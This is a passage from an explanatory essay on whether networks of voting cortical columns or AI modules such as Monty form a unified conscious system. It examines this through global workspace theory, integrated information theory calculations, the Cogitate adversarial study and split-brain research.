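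Monty's scores don't change suddenly either. Suppose two modules have the same hypotheses with the same scores, all their locations match, and they vote repeatedly without new sensations. Let g be the lead of the best hypothesis over the second, and let r be the range from the highest score to the lowest. The scaling before each vote multiplies every difference by 2/r. After one round, the lead grows from g to g(1 + 2/r) and the range from r to r + 2.

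If the range starts at 10 and the lead at 0.5, the lead grows by 0.1 every round, reaching 0.6 after one round and 2.5 after twenty. If it grew by 20% every round, as it does in the first, it would reach about 19 after twenty. The votes strengthen the leading hypothesis, but in this case the growth is steady rather than explosive.

The margin a module needs to converge is also a threshold, but it is only a rule for deciding when to end the trial. Leadholm and colleagues point out that a module has a best hypothesis at every step, and that users can ask for its answer and confidence at any time. Users can also raise the margin to get more accurate answers or lower it to get faster ones, but changing it doesn't make the scores grow more abruptly.

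### One movement at a time

Monty's motor system is a bottleneck because it accepts only one goal for each movement. Global workspace theory connects this kind of limit with consciousness. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* summarises the argument that the brain needs a mechanism to select the most relevant information because a person has to act in a coherent sequence.

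Monty shows that acting in sequence does not by itself require a workspace. Its motor system can choose a movement without choosing one percept or sharing any percept with all the modules.

The information returned to the modules confirms that the bottleneck limits action rather than the content of perception. After choosing an action, the motor system sends a copy of the command to the sensor modules, which use it to update their positions. If the motor system selects one module's goal of moving to a mug's handle, the other modules can account for the movement, but the command doesn't include the first module's prediction that a handle is there.

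The chosen movement does affect what the other modules sense next, so one module's hypothesis can influence the evidence that all of them receive. But this influence depends on moving a sensor, while a person can think about a mug, remember where it is and decide not to use it, all without moving.

### A workspace without a hub

A system can have a workspace without a centre. Baars and colleagues describe the workspace as a "functional hub", a role that different parts of the cortex and thalamus can perform at different times. Seeing a single star on a dark night might depend mainly on V1 and the part of the thalamus connected to it. Seeing a coffee cup might involve several visual areas that represent its shape, colour and texture.

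On their account, coalitions of active areas compete, and the winner broadcasts its content for about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Global broadcasts interfere with one another, so only one can occur at a time. This limits capacity even though there is no single place that all conscious information must enter.

The selection doesn't require a central executive either. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, processors submit information to a competition and the winning item goes to all of them. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes how the machine does this without an executive.

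This gives voting a plausible role in a workspace. Baars and colleagues divide the process into binding, in which a coalition forms, and propagation, in which its content reaches other regions. Columns that agree on an object, such as a cup, could form such a coalition. The anatomy is also compatible with this role. *A Naturalistic Approach to the Hard Problem of Consciousness* notes that Dehaene and others place the workspace's neurons in the superficial layers of the cortex, which include the layer 3 cells that vote in the Thousand Brains theory. According to *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, there is no fundamental reason to exclude V1 from the workspace, so even columns in early visual regions could take part.

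Voting does not propagate signals in the way global workspace theory describes. Baars and colleagues expect each conscious event to have one dominant source, with signals travelling from there to a wide range of receivers and then back. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which a light on a person's left triggered signals from the right visual cortex to both hemispheres. Columns that vote only exchange support for hypotheses they already share. They could form the coalition, but other connections would have to broadcast its content to regions doing something else.

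Hawkins and colleagues propose other long-range connections, but give them narrower functions, such as passing an object's identity to the next region or reporting a movement. To broadcast information about a cup, these connections would have to carry more of the cup's features and reach more kinds of processes. The coalition for the cup would also have to compete with coalitions for other objects.

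Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and cognitive robotics, proposed a more anatomical account in his 2010 book *Embodiment and the Inner Life*. He identified the workspace with the brain's "connective core", a set of densely connected regions that link otherwise separate processes. The core has no single central region, but it can carry only limited information, so coalitions of processes have to compete to use it. Baars and colleagues cite Dharmendra Modha and Raghavendra Singh's map of connections in the macaque brain, which contains a densely connected "inner core".

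Under Shanahan's proposal, the layout of the voting connections matters. If every column voted with a random subset of the others, there would be no shared core of connections for coalitions of columns to compete for. If most votes between distant regions passed through a core, the anatomy could give rise to competition. But the votes would still need to carry information that regions outside the coalition could use.

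### An AI design with an explicit workspace

The "global latent workspace" of Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai shows what voting would need to add to count as a global workspace. It connects AI modules trained for different tasks, such as vision, language and movement. Each module has its own "latent space", in which a list of numbers represents the main features of its input. The workspace is another latent space that translates between the modules' spaces.

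When attention connects a module to the workspace, the system copies the module's representation into the workspace and translates it into the formats of all the other modules. For example, a picture of a tiger could produce one representation that the language module can use to name the animal and another that the motor module can use to start an escape. VanRullen and Kanai distinguish between making information available and using it, so a translation for a module that is not connected at that moment stays in the workspace without changing the module. Connected modules can send signals back, and VanRullen and Kanai suggest that the resulting loop may correspond to ignition.

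VanRullen's group has since built working versions. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) extends the approach to agents that use a model of their environment to learn how to act. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues, 2026) tests how a workspace can select reliable sources when others are noisy.

Their system converts each source i, such as an image or a text, into a workspace representation gᵢ. It then combines the representations using weights αᵢ that add up to 1:

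z = tanh(Σ αᵢgᵢ)

The tanh function keeps each number in the result between −1 and 1. To choose the weights, the system first combines all the sources equally, then compares each source with this mixture and gives more weight to those with higher matching scores. If an image scored 2 and a text scored 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The system learns during training which comparisons help filter out noise.

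The researchers trained the workspace on clean data, then kept it fixed while they trained the attention mechanism on noisy data. One test used simple shapes, represented as images, text and lists of attributes. The attention mechanism had 4,544 adjustable parameters, while two competing systems had 92,578 and 113,340. It outperformed both at most noise levels not used in training. It could also apply what it learned on one task to other tasks. In another test, one source was always noisy during training but sometimes clean afterwards. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, so the mechanism had learned something general about recognising a reliable source.

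Another test, without added noise, was to identify films' genres from their posters and plot summaries. The system scored 65.3 on a scale that combines precision and completeness across genres, and 60.4 when the weights were random. Several established systems scored between 54 and 63, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the new system used the genre labels differently during training.

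These experiments show that a shared space can combine different kinds of information and that selection can improve the result, but they test only part of the theory. The system processes static examples and forms a weighted mixture, so a source's access to the shared space doesn't have to be all-or-none. It also doesn't query modules in sequence to solve a complex problem. But it can combine information from an image and a text in one representation, while voting leaves the look and feel of a cup in separate columns.

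A workspace may also develop in a system that has no separate component for it. *A global workspace in language models*, a page from Dehaene's research group Unicog, describes Anthropic's finding that its language model Claude has a divide similar to the one between conscious and unconscious information in people. Monty is less likely to develop a workspace by itself, because its voting rule is fixed, and learning new objects does not change what the votes contain or where they go.

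### The smallest change to Monty

Monty already has some of what a workspace needs. Its messages have a standard format, a pose with optional features, and its motor system can select between competing proposals. The simplest addition would be a shared store with room for only a few messages. Modules would submit their best hypotheses together with features such as colour, and a selection process would admit some of them. The store would then send its contents to every learning module and to the motor system.

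Selection would have to depend on the current goal and what the store already contained, as well as on confidence. If it depended on confidence alone, a familiar table would regularly exclude an unfamiliar object that mattered more to the task. If someone wanted a drink, for example, a cup in the store should increase the priority of information about whether it was full.

The learning modules would also need to change. A module sensing the table would have to treat the message "cup, 40 centimetres ahead" as information about its surroundings, not as a vote about the table. One way to do this would be for some modules to model how objects are arranged. Groups of modules could still use voting to recognise each object before competing for the store.

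If the store had room for two messages, it could hold a visual module's report of a white cup and a touch module's report of a warm one. The poses in the two reports would show whether both were about the same cup. A planning module could then choose the cup because it was both white and warm. This would be access unity, which voting alone can't provide.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) divides a workspace's functions into taking up information, broadcasting it and processing it serially. A store that only received and sent messages would perform the first two. To process information serially, it would also have to keep some contents over several steps and use them to decide which module to query next. Dehaene's version of the theory also requires the selected information to trigger self-sustaining activity.

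Even with all this in place, the modules might not use the store. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes an AI system with competition and broadcast, and tests of whether its modules use what they receive. In each round, modules compete to contribute to a shared message, which all of them can read in the next round. The competition includes a "null" option, so the system doesn't have to give all the weight to the modules' messages. The design also lets the broadcast affect the answer only through what the receiving modules do with it. Without such restrictions, a trained system can learn to bypass its broadcast.

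A similar test would work in Monty. Researchers could replace "mug" with "bowl" in the shared store while leaving the sensations and votes unchanged. If modules meant to use the store then planned for a bowl, the broadcast would be affecting their behaviour. If they still planned to grasp a handle, they would be getting their information elsewhere, and the store would not be working as a workspace.

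## Would integrated information theory find one conscious system or many?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is about phenomenal unity, whereas global workspace theory is mainly about access unity. IIT starts from the fact that an experience is a single whole and asks what a physical system must be like to have one. Its answer depends on how strongly the parts of the system affect one another, not on a hub, a broadcast or agreement about what is being sensed.

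Nobody appears to have calculated what IIT implies for a network of voting columns, but the theory's published calculations on very small networks show what the answer would depend on.

### From experience to physical requirements

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. They begin with five properties that they consider true of every conceivable experience. From each one they infer a requirement, or postulate, for the physical system that has the experience:

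- **Intrinsicality.** An experience exists for whoever has it, so the system must have causes and effects within itself.
- **Information.** An experience is specific, so the system's current state must pick out a particular past state and a particular next state.
- **Integration.** An experience is a whole, so the system must do this as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not.
- **Exclusion.** An experience contains certain things and no others, so the system must consist of a definite set of units.
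- **Composition.** An experience has structure, such as a body on a bed in a room, so groups of units within the system must have their own causes and effects, and these must overlap.

Albantakis and colleagues support integration by arguing that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not unified ends up imagining two unified experiences. Bayne and Chalmers suspected something similar but left the matter open. Albantakis and colleagues treat the unity of experience as beyond doubt, but they describe the step from experience to physical requirements as an inference to a good explanation. A reader could accept all five properties of experience and still reject that step.

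### What a division would cost

To apply the theory, a researcher needs to know how likely each state of the system is to lead to every other state. In principle, the researcher can measure this by putting the system into every possible state and observing what happens next, while holding units outside the system fixed in their current state as background.

The next step is to find the past state and the next state that the current state specifies most strongly. The researcher then divides the units into parts and replaces the signals into a part, out of it, or both, with random noise. If the division makes the selected states less probable, the connections between the parts mattered. For the next state, the loss is

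φₑ = p × log₂(p / p′)

where p is the probability that the current state leads to the selected next state, and p′ is the same probability after the division. For the past state, it is

φ꜀ = q × log₂(r / r′)

where q is the probability that the selected past state, and not some other, produced the current one. The probabilities that this past state would lead to the current one, before and after the division, are r and r′.

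Of the many ways to divide a system, integrated information theory uses the one with the smallest loss in proportion to the number of possible connections it cuts. System integrated information, written φₛ, is the smaller of φₑ and φ꜀ at that division.

Suppose two units each copy the other's last state, and both are on. Both will certainly be on at the next step, so p is 1. If noise replaces both signals, each unit has an even chance of being on, so p′ is ¼ and the loss is 1 × log₂ 4, or 2. The calculation for the past gives the same result. Cutting only one connection gives a loss of 1, the same loss per connection. In a tie the theory uses the larger loss, so φₛ is 2.

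Suppose the first unit copies only itself, while the second still copies the first. No other unit receives the second unit's outgoing signals, so noise in them changes nothing and φₛ is zero. A column that received votes but did not influence the other columns would therefore not belong to the same conscious system as them.

### One winner among overlapping systems

A cortex contains an enormous number of overlapping candidate systems, including every column, every pair of columns and the cortex as a whole. Many of them may have some integrated information. Under the exclusion postulate, the candidate with the highest φₛ is a conscious system, called a *complex*, and every candidate that shares a unit with it is ruled out. The search then repeats among the remaining units until all of them have been sorted.

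Under integrated information theory, a candidate system has no experience of its own if it overlaps with one that has more integrated information, even if the difference is small. According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, such a system exists at best from the perspective of another conscious being.

A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness a complex has. It is the sum of the integrated information in the complex's *distinctions*, which are groups of units with their own cause and effect, and in the *relations* where distinctions overlap. The two quantities can differ greatly. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) includes a ring of six units, each copying the one before it. The ring is a complex with a φₛ of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65 because no group larger than one unit has a cause and effect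 of its own. A lattice of six units with different functions and overlapping connections has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

The ring has no hub, and adding one can reduce integration. In another of the six-unit networks, one unit was a bottleneck that exchanged signals with all the others. That network split into one pair and four single units because many different past states could have led to the same current state.

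### Strong clusters and weak links

Connections are dense within columns and sparser between them. Advocates of IIT call a weak boundary like this a *fault line*. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of fault lines in networks of four noisy units, all switched off. φₛ was 0.34 when the connections formed a symmetrical pattern with no weak boundary, and 0.15 when the units formed two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them.

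The second network is still integrated to some degree, but to be a complex it must also have a higher φₛ than any of its parts. Marshall and colleagues did not report values for the pairs alone, but these can be calculated from their formula and connection strengths. If one pair in the network of two pairs is held off, the probability that both units of the other pair stay off is 0.91, and it falls to 0.64 if noise replaces the signals between those two units. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 0.51. Multiplying this by 0.46, the probability of the selected past state, gives a φₛ of about 0.24. The same calculation for two neighbouring units in the symmetrical network gives about 0.06.

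| Network | φₛ of all four units | φₛ of one pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault line | 0.34 | 0.06 | One complex of four |
| Two strong pairs, weakly linked | 0.15 | 0.24 | Two complexes of two |

Single units and groups of three score lower than the winners in both networks. The same number of units can therefore form one conscious system or two, depending only on how they are connected.

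Larger examples work the same way. Albantakis and colleagues found that three weakly linked pairs formed three complexes. One of Marshall and colleagues' networks, with eight units, split into a single unit with a strong connection to itself (0.49), a cluster of five (0.12) and a pair (0.06).

If the whole network of voting columns has the highest φₛ, integrated information theory would find one conscious system, and no column would have an experience of its own. If each column has a higher φₛ than any larger group it belongs to, each would be a separate conscious system. The network as a whole would then not be conscious, and nothing in it would experience the cup as both seen and felt. A group of intermediate size can also have the highest φₛ. In a published network of six units, the whole had a φₛ of 0.15 and a group of four units had 0.27, so the four formed a complex without the other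 two.

#### Which outcome is more likely?

Some details of the 2017 neural model favor one conscious system, and others favor many. A cell in the output layer can receive as much support from another column as from its own, so there is no obvious place to divide the columns' output layers. But each column also has an input layer, and the more strongly a column's layers affect each other, the more likely it is that the column would be a separate conscious system under the theory.

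Columns could also be units of a larger complex rather than competing complexes. The theory allows units of any size, from molecules to brain regions, and selects the size that gives the resulting complex the highest φₛ. A unit has to be more integrated than any of its parts, but not necessarily more integrated than the complex it belongs to. Tightly connected columns are therefore compatible with a single conscious system.

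Albantakis and colleagues expect one large complex in the human brain, mainly in the back of the cortex, where specialised cells form a dense lattice. The rest of the brain might break up into many small complexes. If so, columns at the front of the cortex could vote with those at the back without being part of the same conscious system. This is a conjecture from anatomy, since nobody can calculate φₛ for a brain. Six units already have 63 possible subsets to check, and each added unit roughly doubles the number.

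Tononi uses the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, to illustrate the importance of connections between modules. It has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but its modules lack lateral connections, and removing it hardly affects consciousness. A cortex whose columns did not vote might likewise contribute little to consciousness. Under IIT, the voting connections could then be essential to consciousness because they let columns affect one another, not because they produce agreement.

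### Why consensus does not settle the question

Two unconnected columns can agree, for example when each recognises the same mug from its own patch of skin. But their joint φₛ is zero, because separating them changes nothing.

Under integrated information theory, even a complete record of a network's behaviour would not show how many conscious systems it contains. Albantakis and colleagues compared three circuits that each counted eight coins using three units. All three produced the same outputs and went through an equivalent sequence of overall states, but their units were connected differently. Two of the circuits were complexes with a φₛ of 2, but one had a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third had a φₛ of zero and split into separate systems, because one unit affected the other two but received no input from them. Two networks of columns could likewise reach the same consensus through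 the same steps but contain different numbers of conscious systems.

Columns also don't need to reach consensus to form one complex, because the formula for φₛ doesn't refer to what the units represent. The columns that disagree when a person sees a mosaic during rivalry could still belong to one complex if they affected one another strongly enough. Unlike voting, IIT can therefore explain how a mosaic can be a single experience.

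Reaching a consensus may even reduce integration. When a network settles on the same answer from many starting points, its final state gives little information about where it started. If eight combinations of candidates would each have led to the present consensus with equal probability, then q is ⅛, and φ꜀ is an eighth of what it would be if the past were certain. Marshall and colleagues found a related effect in a network of four units that each followed a different rule. When they gave one unit the same rule as another, the information that the current state carried about the past fell from 4 to 1.5. The Thousand Brains theory relies on many columns with overlapping knowledge, which could similarly reduce their integration, although the columns are not exact copies because their inputs and models differ.

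Under the 2017 voting rule, votes cannot change which cells fire if each column's own sensations fit only one object. IIT treats the sensory input as part of the fixed background, so cutting the votes in that case would change nothing, and the columns together would have a φₛ of zero. Votes would make a difference while the sensations were ambiguous. Taken literally, the rule implies that columns with clear evidence for the same object are less integrated than columns that are still undecided. The effect would probably be weaker in real neurons, because votes could change their firing rate or timing even when the winning object stayed the same.

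#### Silent columns

A unit does not have to be active to belong to a complex either. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of five units with 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. When one active unit switched off, the number of distinctions stayed the same and Φ fell only somewhat. When they fixed that unit off so that it could never switch on, it dropped out of the complex, leaving four units with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35.

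The unit was silent in both cases, but in the first it could still have become active and affected the others. A column with nothing to recognise and no votes to send could therefore contribute to an experience, while a disabled column could not. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that an almost inactive cortex could support an experience of empty space. In early deep sleep, by contrast, cells keep their anatomical connections but largely lose the ability to influence one another through them.

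### Cortex, neuromorphic chips and ordinary computers

In the cortex, columns and their connections are physical, so the calculation applies to them directly. For an artificial system with the same design, the answer could be different depending on its hardware.

Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons. Engineers could build one with a separate circuit for each column and dedicated wires for the votes. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if it met all the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a human brain's. A neuromorphic version of the columns could therefore be one complex or many, for the same reasons as in the cortex. However, many existing chips send signals between artificial neurons as packets over shared wiring. IIT applies to a chip's physical connections, which in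 these chips differ from the connections of the network they imitate.

Monty is software that runs on ordinary computers. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple stored-program computer that simulates a small network. The computer can reproduce everything the network does without having the same causal structure, and the paper argues that this holds whatever function the network performs. On this view, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and perhaps even the neurons in the person's brain, without having the person's experience.

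The argument implies that the candidates for consciousness in Monty are groups of physical components, such as transistors, rather than learning modules. A vote between two modules is a set of numbers that the processor reads and writes, and one processor can update both modules in turn using the same circuits. *Consciousness* (2014), a defence of the theory, suggests that a computer would break up into many tiny complexes that exist at the speed of its clock, because each component connects directly to only a few others. If Monty's hardware contained many conscious systems, they would not correspond to its modules, and a consensus among the modules would not unite them.

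Functionalists reject this conclusion because they think consciousness depends on what a system does and how its processes are organised. On their view, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains, software that perfectly reproduced the organisation of a conscious system would be conscious too. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges IIT with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with artificial ones. If the replacements work perfectly, the person will behave normally and report no change. Anyone who thinks the wrong hardware would end consciousness has to accept that it could disappear without the person ever saying so.

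That problem also makes IIT harder to test. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a network without feedback can reproduce the outputs of any network with feedback. Both would give the same reports, even though the first has no integrated information and the second may have a great deal, so no experiment that relies on reports could show which is conscious. Advocates reply that people know their own experience directly, so researchers can test the theory on human brains first and then extend it to other systems. Findlay and colleagues' conclusion about computers extends the theory in this way, so it is no better supported than the theory itself.

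Tononi still holds this position. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites an article he wrote with Anil Seth and Ned Block in *Nature* that year, "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be".

### The conscious grid

If causal structure is enough for consciousness, some very simple devices should be highly conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. His example was a circuit that decodes an error-correcting code. Its parts are so interconnected that a large enough version would have more integrated information than a human brain, although it does nothing most people would call intelligent.

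Tononi accepted the implication and offered an even simpler example, a flat grid of XOR gates. A two-input XOR gate switches on when exactly one input is on. In his reply, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson estimated that the integrated information of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates. A grid of a million gates would have about ten times as much as a grid of 10,000. A single row of gates would have very little, however long it was.

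Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide here, as it was when people thought the Sun went round the Earth. He also asked Aaronson to imagine staring at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes a vast number of places, each near or far from others and to the left or right of them. On Tononi's view, a grid of connected elements could explain these relations, whether the elements were on or off.

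Early visual areas contain maps of the visual field in which neighbouring columns are connected, rather like a grid. Integrated information theory could therefore use these connections to explain spatial unity, even if no votes passed along them. Agreement among columns about objects does not explain that kind of unity.

Aaronson replied that a theory of consciousness has to get the clearest cases right, just as a thermometer has to show that boiling water is hotter than ice; otherwise it is measuring something else. He also accused Tononi of inconsistency. Tononi treats it as an established fact that the cerebellum is unconscious and counts it as a success that IIT gives this result, but he does not count it as a failure that IIT finds a grid of logic gates conscious. Aaronson added that looking at a rope is also an experience of ordered places, yet under IIT a row of gates would not be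 conscious.

The charge of inconsistency seems fair. People who lose their cerebellum can report that their own experience continues, but this doesn't show that the cerebellum had no experience of its own. If intuition can settle that case, it should probably also count against the claim that the grid is conscious.

Aaronson's calculations used an earlier version of the measure. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, has since proved a similar result for version 4.0. The proof concerns rings of XOR units, each of which combines its own state with those of its next two neighbours. Every such ring with at least eight units is a complex, provided that the number of units is not a multiple of three. When all the units are on, Φ is at least

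2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

for a ring of N units, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 20 units this is about 27 million, compared with 11,452 for the six-unit lattice. The current theory therefore implies that simple rings can have as much consciousness as one likes, and its supporters have to accept this or change the theory.

Integrated information theory could find a single conscious system in a network of cortical columns, but it could just as easily find one in a ring of logic gates that models nothing.

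### Testing two theories together

Researchers have also compared IIT with global workspace theory in the laboratory. Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium and agreed in advance which results would count against each side. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

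The study involved 256 people. Functional MRI scans were done on 120, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two particular images, such as one face and one object. Most of the analysis used images from the categories they could ignore, so that the results would reflect seeing an image more than doing a task.

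The theories made different predictions about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the posterior cortex, at the back:

| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Most of it is at the back; adding the front does not help | The front must carry it too | Category at back and front; orientation clear only at the back |
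| What happens while the image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; no predicted response at the front when the image disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and areas for faces or objects, throughout | Areas for faces or objects and the front, briefly | The planned measure supported neither prediction |

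A computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using data from electrodes at the back of the brain. With data from the front, accuracy was about 70%, and only for a few tenths of a second. Adding the front data to the back data did not improve accuracy. This fits integrated information theory, but it also fits global workspace theory, in which the front broadcasts information without adding to it.

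None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues considered this the biggest problem for global workspace theory. The method was sensitive enough to find the pattern in visual areas, and participants' experience clearly changed when the image was replaced by a blank screen. The front of the brain also carried little or no information about an image's orientation or which face or object it showed, although participants could see both.

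The most serious challenge to IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Early visual areas synchronised with areas for faces and objects, but only briefly, at low frequencies, and mostly because both responded when the image appeared. A second, exploratory measure showed brief connections that fitted global workspace theory better than IIT. However, only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, so the test of IIT's prediction was weaker than the overall sample suggests. Information about a face's orientation also faded after half a second, even while the face remained in view.

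Neither set of results directly tests the core of its theory. Nobody measured φₛ, and supporters of IIT could keep the mathematics while changing their view of where the main complex is in the brain or how its activity should look. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged this and declined to name a winner.

The study also bears on Hawkins's claim that voting cells stay active while a person perceives the same object, although it was not designed to test it. Of 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only eight, mostly in one part of the temporal lobe, showed activity that lasted as long as the image. The others responded mainly when the face appeared. This pattern does not fit well with stable voting across thousands of columns at every level. But an electrode records many cells together, so it could miss a small number of steadily active ones.

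#### The dispute

After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes this as a low point in the debate. The signatories objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had not tested its central claims. Closer To Truth's *Critiques of integrated information theory* lists the letter and *Nature*'s report on the uproar it caused.

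Erik Hoel, who studied for a PhD with Tononi and later wrote about the theory's failures, still defended it. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that a large panel of experts should not settle such debates by declaration. In 2025, the critics renewed their argument in "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?", and Tononi and colleagues replied with "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?".

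Supporters of IIT read the *Nature* results as confirming their first two predictions but not the third. Supporters of global workspace theory have published their own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study revealed more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. Several other theories make the same predictions about the front or the back of the brain, so even a clear result could not have singled out one theory.

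*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a second collaboration, which plans to compare the theories in experiments on monkeys and mice. Supporters of both theories are again among the authors. In animals, researchers can record from single neurons, which the human study did not do. Such recordings could also show whether a few cells in each column stay active while the rest fall silent.

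## What happens to unity when the connections between columns are cut?

Surgeons sometimes treat drug-resistant epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. This operation, called a callosotomy, is the closest thing to a natural test of voting, because Hawkins and colleagues propose that columns vote partly through connections between the hemispheres.

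### What the voting rule implies

The right hemisphere receives signals mainly from the left half of the visual field and the left hand, and the left hemisphere mainly from the right half and the right hand. After the operation, the columns on each side still have their own models and input, so each hemisphere should still recognise objects.

Cutting the callosum should stop the hemispheres from reaching agreement, but this would matter only when one had evidence that the other lacked. Suppose a person looks straight at a mug whose handle is on the right. The left hemisphere can identify the mug, while the right receives only the image of a curved wall that might belong to a soup can. Votes from the left hemisphere would normally resolve this ambiguity, but after the cut it would remain until the eyes moved and brought the handle into the right hemisphere's half of the view. Because the eyes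 move constantly in everyday life, the loss should be hard to notice.

Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he could "take a human brain, cut it in half, and it still works". He explained that every column is a complete learning system, whereas a deep learning network needs all its parts to do anything. By the same reasoning, a single column would also still work, so we can't infer the number of perceivers from continued function unless everything that recognises a cup is a perceiver.

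His claim that people perceive only the result of the vote has a more direct implication, because there would be two results after the operation. These could belong to two perceivers or to one. A single perceiver is possible because people who see a mosaic during binocular rivalry seem to have one experience that includes several local results.

### The classic findings

Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing these "split-brain" patients in the early 1960s. Sperry shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1981 (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024, *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*). *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on opposing sides of the debate, describes the typical result. Patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick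 out the correct object. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why. In another test, researchers flashed a digit on his left. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number. This looks like two agents communicating, but de Haan and colleagues point out that the pointing might also help a single agent who knows the answer and struggles to say it.

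The results fit the prediction that each hemisphere can recognise objects alone. They are weak evidence for column models, though, because a conventional hierarchy in each hemisphere would produce the same results.

The naming tests also do not isolate voting. To name a spoon that the left hand is holding out of sight, the left hemisphere needs information about an object that none of its columns is sensing. Votes in the 2017 model cannot activate columns that are sensing nothing, so a healthy brain must send other signals across the callosum as well, and a patient who cannot name the spoon has lost those too. A purer test of voting would be to show an ambiguous part of one object on each side and measure how long each hemisphere takes to identify the whole object.

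After the operation, patients generally behave normally around other people and say they feel unchanged. In laboratory tests, most cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the midline match, but they can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would join up. They can also see apparent motion between a dot on one side and a dot on the other, and report where a flash occurred anywhere in the visual field.

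Roughly speaking, information about where things are still crosses between the hemispheres, but much of the information about what they are does not. This fits the 2017 theory, in which columns vote only on an object's identity. If columns also needed the callosum to agree on positions, as Monty's modules need votes to do, we might expect patients to lose more of their spatial abilities. But the surviving abilities are fairly simple, and other pathways could support them.

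### Divided perception, shared responses

In *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) seriously challenged the idea that the operation creates two perceivers. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a completely severed callosum. The patients could not compare stimuli across the midline, but they knew when a stimulus was present anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech, even on trials where they were highly confident.

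De Haan and colleagues describe a patient who was better at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right. Performance depended on the side of the stimulus, as expected if each hemisphere perceives separately, but not on how the patient responded. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits visual perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

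*Visual integration across fixation* reports a similar division in a patient called DDC. Automatic processing of shapes appeared to be split between the hemispheres, but processing seemed unified when the task forced DDC to take a deliberate approach.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offered three other explanations for the shared responses:

- **Cross-cueing.** One hemisphere can inform the other through behaviour, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face.
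- **Subcortical transfer.** Pathways below the cortex survive the operation and may carry crude information about location.
- **Control of both hands.** Either hemisphere may be able to guide either hand in simple pointing tasks.

A 1971 experiment shows how effective cross-cueing can be. A patient, L.B., could name any digit from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but his response time rose steadily with the digit's value. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Accuracy alone would have suggested that his left hemisphere had seen the digit.

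Response times could help settle the dispute. Pinto and colleagues found no significant difference between the hands when patients indicated a location, but Volz and colleagues object that Pinto's team did not report times for the experiments with spoken answers. Much simpler tasks reveal a delay. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a meta-analysis, estimates that after a complete cut, people take about 36 to 61 milliseconds longer to respond to a flash with the hand opposite the flash than with the hand on the same side. The delay is longer than in healthy people, but the signal evidently still gets through.

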